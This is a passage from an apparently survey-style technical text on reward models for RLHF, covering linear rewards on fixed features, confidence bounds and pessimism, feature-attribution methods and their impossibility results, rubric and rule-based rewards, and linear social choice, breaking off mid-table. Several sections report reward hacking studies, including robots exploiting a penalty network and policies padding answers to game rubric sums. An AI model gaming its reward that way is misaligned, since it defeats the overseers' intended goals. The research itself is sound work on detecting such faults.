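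Training can also change how well a weighted sum of the learned features predicts labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares ways of training a strong reward model on a weaker model's labels. For each method, the researchers froze the resulting features and fitted a new linear layer to reliable labels. This layer was 4.12 percentage points more accurate with features from their own method than with features from the simplest method. On two other datasets, without refitting, the advantage was 4.89 and 0.92 points. Both methods originally trained on the same kind of labels, so the features depend on the training method as well as on people's preferences.

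### What comparisons reveal about the weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the standard theory of learning the weights w when the features φ are fixed, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the true reward is exactly w*·φ(x, a) for some w*, and that φ comes from a pretrained model without its last layer. They keep φ fixed to simplify the analysis, but acknowledge in a footnote that reward training also changes φ in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model.

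Suppose there are n comparisons, and let zᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights ŵ that make the observed choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√((1/n) Σᵢ (ŵ·zᵢ − w*·zᵢ)²) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference, measured over the pairs in the data. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The number γ shrinks exponentially as the allowed range of rewards grows, because a comparison with an almost certain result reveals little about how much better the winner is.

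The bound permits large errors on pairs that are rare in the data, and these errors can make a greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring answer, choose a bad one. Suppose three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, each with its own indicator feature. People compare A with B thousands of times but A with C only once. C wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, maximum likelihood puts C's reward as far above A's as the limits on the weights allow, and the greedy policy picks C. The policy therefore loses 0.27 on average, however many more times people compare A with B. The error bound still holds because a large error on one of n pairs adds less to the average as n grows.

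Zhu and colleagues prove that there is a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it has. Their remedy is to be pessimistic. The learner considers every list of weights that the error bound allows, and scores a policy by the worst of them:

ŵ·(φ̄ − v) − f · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖.

Here φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, f is the right side of the error bound, and Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, which measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction. Adding a small constant to Σ keeps the formula defined even if some direction never appears in the data. The vector v is a reference point, needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

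In the example, A is the reference. C appears in only one of the n comparisons, so its norm grows like √n while f shrinks like 1/√n, and the penalty on C stays about the same size. The penalty on B shrinks towards zero, so the learner can treat its estimate of B as reliable without doing the same for C, which won its only comparison by luck.

The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times f times the same norm calculated for the best policy. In the four-action problem this falls as 1/√n, and simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons matched that rate. The bound is useful only if the compared answers cover the kinds of features the best policy produces. When they don't, the theorem still guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as any other policy the data cover well.

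For rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. This term might reflect a weakness of the proof, since they show that with unlimited comparisons the true parameters minimise the training loss. They leave open how to obtain a bound that shrinks to zero as data grows.

### Pessimism in practice

Computing the worst case over all plausible weights is impractical for a large network, so practitioners use substitutes. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for departing from the starting model is one, because it keeps the policy near answers like those in the data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a more direct rule. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the learner should use

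μ − σ²/(2β)

as the reward, where β is again the strength of the penalty. With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the adjusted reward is 0.75. As in the off-switch game, σ² leaves out missing features if the learner computes it only from uncertainty about the weights.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N selection when the true reward is linear in a few directions of the feature space. The learned weights are correct in those directions but include a spurious part in others. If the true and spurious parts both have length 1 and a hundred answers have independent standard normal features, the best answer has an average reward of 2.51, while the answer with the highest learned score averages 1.77. The paper proves that penalising unfamiliar features gives better selections than choosing the highest learned score, by an amount that grows at least as fast as √log N. The proof assumes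 that the true reward does not depend on the penalised directions. The penalty would also apply to an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising their robots for leaving the range of the training data. Performance got even worse, because the robots exploited the network that computed the penalty.

### How papers of 2026 defend fixed features

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) call a linear reward on a fixed representation a standard assumption. They defend it by citing the practice of freezing a pretrained network and training only a light last layer, which takes little compute and limits overfitting. The assumption also helps them protect users' data, which they do by adding noise to each training step. Because the features are fixed and have length at most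 L, no comparison can contribute a gradient longer than 2L, so they know how much noise is enough.

The practice that Cho and Sun cite shows that a linear layer is convenient, but it doesn't show that there are weights on the frozen features that reproduce what people want. The theorem is about estimating those weights, w*, and assumes that they exist. If no weights fit exactly, collecting more comparisons won't remove the remaining error.

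Their other main assumption, about coverage, is that no policy under consideration makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting model does. They argue that this is reasonable because fine-tuning refines a model that is already good. How reasonable it is depends on the penalty strength, β. If rewards lie between −B and B, fine-tuning can make an answer up to exp(2B/β) times as likely, which is about 7 times for B/β = 1 and about 22,000 times for B/β = 5. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the top score to an answer that the starting model produces once in 10,000 times, and the bottom score to everything else. After fine-tuning, that answer makes up 0.07% of outputs if B/β = 1 and 69% if B/β = 5, even though a dataset of a few thousand comparisons might not include it once.

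*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* argues that the usual coverage conditions are too strong, because high-dimensional features rarely meet them. It requires only that the part of any feature vector outside the span of the training data shrinks as prompts accumulate. The error from having only n prompts then falls roughly as 1/√n. But the analysis assumes that the true rewards are available during training, so it doesn't address the problem of learning them from people. It also assumes that the possible answers to a prompt have linearly independent feature vectors. With d features, a prompt can then have at most d possible answers, and any rewards for those answers can be written as a weighted sum of their features. The linear assumption therefore restricts only how rewards on different prompts relate, not the rewards for a single prompt.

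*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also says that its requirement of diverse features is standard in simpler decision problems but may be restrictive for RLHF in general.

A method derived from the linearity assumption can still work where nobody can verify that the assumption holds. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study which states a person should label with numerical rewards. Their theory requires both the reward and the environment's transitions to be linear in known features. In an artificial environment that satisfies this, with 48 states and eight given features, their method needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance possible with every state labelled, while random labelling needed 132. They acknowledge that in continuous control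 such features are generally unknown and the system must learn them. Their proof doesn't cover learned features, but with them the method needed labels for only 0.71% of the states in a simulated running task, compared with 7.06% for random labelling.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also begins with a reward linear in frozen features, which a network learned from recorded behaviour without rewards. Finding the task from people's comparisons is then a convex problem with a few hundred unknowns. But pretraining isn't specific to the task, so the features may not separate good behaviour from bad clearly enough, and Yang and colleagues then fine-tune them on the comparisons.

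Whether to freeze the features may depend on how much data there is. In the baseline experiments in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), frozen and trainable features did about equally well with five to ten comparisons, and trainable features did better with more. The paper's own method, a linear reward on features that people had helped to calibrate, worked best with frozen representations. Zhu and colleagues' confidence bound no longer applies if the features φ change during training, and they list finding one that holds when the features change slowly as an open problem.

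## Explaining rewards by adding up feature contributions, 2016 to 2026

When a network learns its own features, researchers can't tell what the reward depends on by reading a list of weights, so they try to work it out afterwards. The best-known tools use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. These contributions add up to the output, so they explain the reward as a sum even when the network doesn't calculate it by adding a separate term for each input.

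### Three ways to divide a score

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's output for a given text. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the new outputs and fits a weighted sum of the remaining words to them, counting texts close to the original most heavily. In one test, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, it may have no faithful linear explanation, so they suggest reporting how well the sum fits.

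Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain an output with the same formula,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. They wanted the contributions to add up to the model's output, and a missing feature to contribute nothing. They also required that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its contribution must not fall. Only one formula of this kind meets all three requirements. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members:

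φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

Here S runs over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. φᵢ is therefore the average change in the output when feature i is added, if the features are added one at a time in a random order. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates v(S) by averaging over possible values of the missing features. For a linear reward with independent features, φᵢ is wᵢ times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the weights are easy to recover.

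Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. It adds up the effect of each input along the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. For example, if the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers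 should report theirs, including the baseline and what it means for a feature to be missing.

### One half each

In the earlier example, the reward is 1 if an answer is both helpful and safe, and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is an answer that is neither, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over both orders, so each feature gets 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the same result when the reward is written as the product h·s of helpfulness and safety. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from h = s = 0 to h = s = 1, the slope with respect to either feature is α, which averages 1/2.

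Three very different rewards give the same attributions for an answer that is helpful and safe.

| Reward | Helpfulness | Safety | Cost of removing one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both hold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1/2 for each that holds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if at least one holds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is the reward for both features, minus the rewards for each alone, plus the reward for neither. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the features involved, but removing any one of them removes the whole interaction. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell whether an unsafe answer would lose all, half or none of its reward.

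Attributions for other answers can mislead too. Under the first reward, a helpful but unsafe answer earns 0, and with the same baseline both features get an attribution of 0, although making the answer safe would raise its reward to 1. If the baseline is instead the average over all four combinations, helpfulness gets +1/8 and safety gets −3/8. Helpfulness then gets credit even though removing it would not change the reward. The best linear fit to this reward similarly overestimates the reward for helpful but unsafe answers.

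### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution can fail even when features don't interact. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

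Suppose a reward depends only on a car's speed, and is 0 when the car is parked and 1 at 50 km/h. With a parked car as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution of speed at 50 km/h to be 1, whether the reward would rise, fall or stay the same if the car went slightly faster. The linearity property extends this to models with other features that don't affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

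They describe the user's task as choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature near the input, or that it falls. The user applies some rule to the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it switches to the second when that is true. Both are for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem is that

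specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that engineers who use SHAP on real networks are wrong half the time.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, though a similar proof works if the feature takes more than a few separate values. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must include functions that behave in either of the two ways within that range and continue outside it in a couple of linear pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and attributions give the right answer for them. The reward for being both helpful and safe has only yes-or-no features, so its problem is separate from the one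 the theorem describes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

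### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. For a larger change, the user can make the change and observe the model's output. For a model with ten features whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In general, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

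Another remedy is to show that the model is simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. SHAP does not meet this weak standard for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature, but it does when the depth has a known limit. Gradients likewise become informative when their size and rate of change are limited. Anyone who relies on such an explanation for safety would therefore need separate evidence that the reward model's complexity is limited.

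Measuring interactions would distinguish the three rewards in the table, but each added feature doubles the number of combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measures interactions among five components of the instructions given to AI agents, which requires testing 32 combinations. It finds that choosing components greedily, one at a time, is unreliable. Attributing the output to groups of features takes less computation, but someone has to find the right groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends this approach after proving that single-feature attributions fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features. If helpfulness and safety form one group, the group gets an attribution of 1, which equals the drop in reward from removing it.

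Correlated features are hard even to rank by importance. Equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking can be both stable across these models and faithful to each. The paper proposes averaging over an ensemble of models, but the average may not describe the particular reward model that a company uses for training.

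### Faults found in learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell made an early attempt to explain learned reward functions in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games, then computed gradients or blurred parts of the screen to see which parts affected the prediction. In one grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The gradients suggested that the network used only the picture after the move, although the true rule also needs the picture before it. The researchers guessed that the network predicted a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

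They checked this by constructing new pictures. When they removed the goal block, the network predicted a reward close to 1. When they included two goal blocks and the agent covered one of them, it predicted about 0 instead of 1. These tests confirmed the fault, but it didn't affect behaviour in the environments they tried. In a version with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. The fault would have affected behaviour if the environment had contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, because the agent would have earned the learned reward by going to that object.

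In the Atari game Seaquest, the score display was the most important region of the screen for the learned reward's predictions. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on the learned reward still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the agents scored 712 and 1,746 respectively. A large change in a reward's output may leave the best policy unchanged, as with potential shaping, while a small change can alter the best policy by swapping the top two options. Attribution measures only changes in output, so it can't show whether the best policy changes. Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients and Shapley values, which performed poorly, and they warn that such tools could give engineers "a false sense of security".

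In a language-model reward model, each layer adds to the list of numbers that a linear output layer turns into the score, so the score is exactly the sum of contributions from the layers' components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, computed these contributions for two reward models with 64 components each. As a check, he replaced each component's activations on the better answer with those from the worse answer and reran the network. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing its activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one example, the largest contribution came from a component in the last layer, while the largest effect came from one in the first. Replacing an early component's activations changes everything computed after it, and other components can compensate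 when a late one is changed. These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, but they show that an exact breakdown of the score can be a misleading guide to what changing a component would do.

Other researchers describe the causes in words and test them by rewriting answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) changes attributes of an answer, chosen from a fixed list, and observes how the reward model's preferences change. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose behaviours that a reward model favours, without a fixed list. For each proposal, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls.

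Across three reward models, 19% to 23% of explanations from the fixed-list method passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 38% to 48% for the trained explainer. Most explanations failed, even those from the trained explainer. Some of these failures could be due to interactions between features, since a correct explanation can fail when the reward depends on two features together. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for answers that are both helpful and safe and 0 for all others, and the better answer is both while the worse one is neither. Removing helpfulness from the better answer lowers its reward by 1, but adding helpfulness to the worse answer doesn't change its reward because that answer is still unsafe.

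He and colleagues used the explainer to find six suspected biases in one reward model, including padding, polished wording and restating what the user said. They then added such biases to answers that people had rejected, and trained reward models to keep preferring the better answers. To check whether extra training alone explained the gains, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench and then JudgeBiasBench, which both test resistance to superficial features.

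| Reward model | Before | Ordinary extra data | Data aimed at the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% / 62.6% | 74.8% / 65.1% | 77.8% / 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% / 69.0% | 76.2% / 70.1% | 78.7% / 74.5% |
| Skywork | 76.9% / 75.8% | 77.6% / 76.4% | 78.0% / 76.6% |

Ordinary data accounted for more than half of the improvement on the first test. On the second, the targeted data produced most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. This is fairly good evidence that the explanations identified real faults in those two models, though the improvement for Skywork was small. *RewardExplainer* doesn't report whether language models trained against the corrected rewards behaved better.

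Additive explanations are better suited to some other uses. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the parts of an answer, so that reinforcement learning gets feedback before the answer ends. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for single words or word fragments. If the shares add up to the original score and there is no discounting, every complete answer keeps its total reward. Training therefore requires only that the shares add up, not that each one measures the effect of removing a word.

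*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a bad answer that got a high reward to training examples whose features, averaged together, match it. This is sound for a linear reward, because the reward of an average is the average of the rewards. The paper also applies the method to nonlinear rewards, where the argument is weaker because a very short answer and a very thorough one may both deserve high rewards when one halfway between them does not. Other work builds reward models on sparse autoencoders, so that the contributions come from learned features instead of words.

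### What a safety case can use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Attribution can help disprove one. If an attribution suggests a fault and changing the input confirms it, as with the missing goal block, the fault exists regardless of any general theorems about attribution. But when features interact, an attribution of zero for safety doesn't show that safety has no effect on the reward, and a positive attribution for helpfulness doesn't show that a more helpful answer would get a higher reward.

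An attribution can support a claim about removing a feature if the feature's interactions with other features are also bounded. For Shapley values, if those interactions have a total size of at most ε, replacing the feature with its baseline value lowers the reward by its attribution, to within ε. In the table of three rewards, ε is 1 for the first and last, so the claim is nearly useless for them. For the second, which scores each condition separately, ε is 0 and the claim is exact.

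The limit also has to hold for the answers the trained system will produce, which can differ greatly from the ones people examined. Tien and colleagues' robot learned to spin at speeds far outside its reward model's training data. Fixing a fault can also cause such a change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how a penalty for long answers can shift a system towards other features that are correlated with reward. The paper proves that developers can tell whether this has happened by testing the trained system's own outputs and tracking features other than length, although they still have to know which features to track.

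## Weighted sums of people's preferences and written principles, 2024 to 2026

Engineers can also choose a reward's features before training by describing them in words. This used to be impractical for text because no program could reliably determine whether an answer was judgmental or recommended a safe dose. Language models can now make such judgments, so since 2024 engineers have returned to using named features in reward design.

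### Rules as features

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained models to refuse unsafe requests without also refusing safe ones. They wrote yes-or-no statements about answers, for example that an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities are the features φᵢ. The reward for an answer a to a prompt x is

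R(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x, a),

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights to about 6,700 prompts with four ranked answers each. For each pair in which a is better than b, the fit minimises max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a)), which is zero once a leads by at least 1. With only about twenty features for each type of request, this takes a few minutes on a laptop.

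Some of the features are products. An ideal refusal must decline the request without judging the user, so Mu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the relevant statements to get a feature for ideal answers. Like the earlier product of helpfulness and safety, this feature lets the reward reflect an interaction while remaining a weighted sum.

The table shows how human evaluators rated three models.

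| Safety training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The combined score gives the two kinds of error equal weight, so a developer who thinks an unsafe answer is much worse than an unnecessary refusal could still prefer the model trained on human labels.

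The features are also known only as well as the grader can judge them. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest judged 43.8% correctly.

### A checklist for every question

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then checks each criterion, and the reward is

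r(x, a) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, a) / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall counts for 0.9. As an alternative to this explicit sum, the judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, applying the formula and recommending the safe dose, plus three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall. The weights total 5.3. Under the weighted sum, an answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, higher than the 2.9/5.3 = 0.55 for a short answer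 that applies the formula, recommends the safe dose and avoids the pitfall.

Gunjal and colleagues got the best overall results with the single rating, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". On 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained on single ratings with a rubric scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings without a rubric. The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a separate comparison, the full rubric gave 37.2%, the rubric without importance labels 38.8%, and the essential criteria alone 34.9%. A generic list of criteria also did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what particular questions required.

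Some rubrics also list undesirable properties and give credit for avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where gₖ is 1 if property k is present, and the two sums in the numerator cover the desirable and undesirable properties. Under this formula an empty answer avoids every fault, so if faults make up a third of the total weight, it scores one third.

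### The same criteria combined in different ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the weighted sum itself causes harm. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and had a language model judge its answers on two measures. Coverage is how well the answers meet the detailed criteria for each HealthBench case, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is how well they meet criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

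| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall judgment | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The second, third and fourth rows use the same criteria. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, and two other ways of combining the criteria did better on both measures. When the model trained on the weighted sum was told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

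The weighted sum explains the drop better than length alone does. When the researchers made answers 42% shorter, appropriateness was still only 27.1. Under a weighted sum, the credit for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care is difficult, but a model can remind almost anyone to drink water.

Grouping changes this incentive. If group k has total weight w̃ₖ and qᵢ is 1 when criterion i holds, the reward becomes

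R = Σₖ w̃ₖ Πᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ w̃ₖ,

with each product running over the criteria in one group. Take three criteria of weight 1 in the same group, and suppose the model meets them independently. If it meets each of the other two half the time, making the third more likely is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 as much per unit of probability as an ungrouped criterion of weight 1 would be worth 1. If it meets each of the others a tenth of the time, the value falls to 0.03.

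The researchers saw the difference before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9.

The earlier paper on reward hacking found a similar gap between rubric scores and overall quality, but attributed it to rubrics that omit important ways to fail, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criterion scores. The table supports both explanations. Changing only how the criteria combine recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points. But the model trained on one overall judgment was still 17 points below the untrained model, even though its reward had no explicit sum. No criterion penalised burying the main advice under unrequested material.

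The effect also depends on the subject. In writing, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points. In science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while regrouping the original criteria or judging them together recovered at most 3.2.

### Vetoes and prerequisites

If the dose is unsafe, nothing else in the answer should count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore multiplies the weighted sum by a gate. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more of them score between 0.5 and 1, and is 1 otherwise. A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition. In the bicarbonate example, the answer with the wrong dose would score 0, and the short correct one would keep its 0.55.

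A very large weight on the safe dose would also rank the correct answer first, but it wouldn't be a veto, because a model that rarely gets the dose right could still raise its score by adding extras.

Vetoes make learning harder, though. These training methods compare several answers to the same question, and if every answer fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell to 33.5. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as requiring every criterion, so a strict veto isn't always necessary.

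Complementary criteria cause a similar problem. An explanation of why a dose is safe is worth little if the dose is wrong, but a weighted sum gives it full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph linking the criteria and calculates the reward from it. Someone must work out the links for each question, much as a designer has to know which product features to add.

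Other faults are easier to fix while keeping the sum. Suppose a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when an answer meets it and 0.2 when it doesn't, and scores another 0.6 when met and 0.5 when not. With equal weights, meeting the first raises the reward seven times as much as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) reduces such differences by limiting each score to the range between the typical low and high scores for the current set of answers before adding the scores up.

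*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces assigned points with a statistical model of the kind used to score exams. The model estimates a single underlying quality from the pattern of criteria met. On hard medical and scientific criteria, this improved results by 2.8 to 5.6 points over the standard method. In the standard form of this model, the estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, with larger weights for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones more sharply. The gain may therefore come from better weights. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, and a veto fits that assumption poorly.

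### Weights that people can read and change

A developer can find and remove an unwanted incentive in a weighted sum, but not in a single overall judgment. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. They fitted weights for 89 of these criteria to rankings of answers by language models that used the constitution as a guide.

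For one model, Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy had a positive fitted weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see the error and replace the weight with a penalty. After training, the model's ratings of a poem or argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. This constraint resembles Syed and Schapire's assumption that the designer knows the sign of every weight.

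The criteria also avoid some nonlinearity. Feedback can be too harsh or too gentle, so the best value on a single scale of harshness would be somewhere in the middle, and a linear reward cannot peak there. Gaebler and colleagues score excessive harshness and excessive softness separately, so more of either is always worse.

Leaving out a feature can even be useful. Their rubric records whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits. When the researchers added stereotyped preferences to the training labels for job recommendations, models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards picked up little of it. But leaving out a feature would also prevent the reward from learning a legitimate preference that depends on it.

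These experiments optimise the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues chose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained models to imitate it. They warn that stronger optimisation could exploit behaviours missing from the rubric.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

Even when everyone uses the same features, people can weight them differently, and training has to combine their comparisons into one reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this problem linear social choice. Each person ranks answers by a weighted sum of shared, known features, and the learner looks for a single list of weights θ that minimises

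Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(θ·x_b − θ·x_a),

summed over all ordered pairs of answers. Here x_a lists the features of answer a, and n(a ≻ b) is the number of people who prefer a to b. The Bradley–Terry model uses ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

Under a basic requirement called Pareto optimality, an answer that everyone prefers to another should get the higher learned reward. Ge and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any other loss from a broad class of convex functions, can violate this requirement.

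The construction starts with three answers whose features are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose two people rank them a, b, c and a third ranks them c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit puts b's reward halfway between those of a and c. The midpoint of a and c is (1, ½), which differs from b only in the second feature, so b's reward can be halfway only if that feature has no weight. The learned weights are about (0.47, 0).

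We now add a near-copy of each answer. The table uses weights of (1, 3) for the first two people and (−1, 0) for the third.

| Answer | Features | First two people | Third person | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
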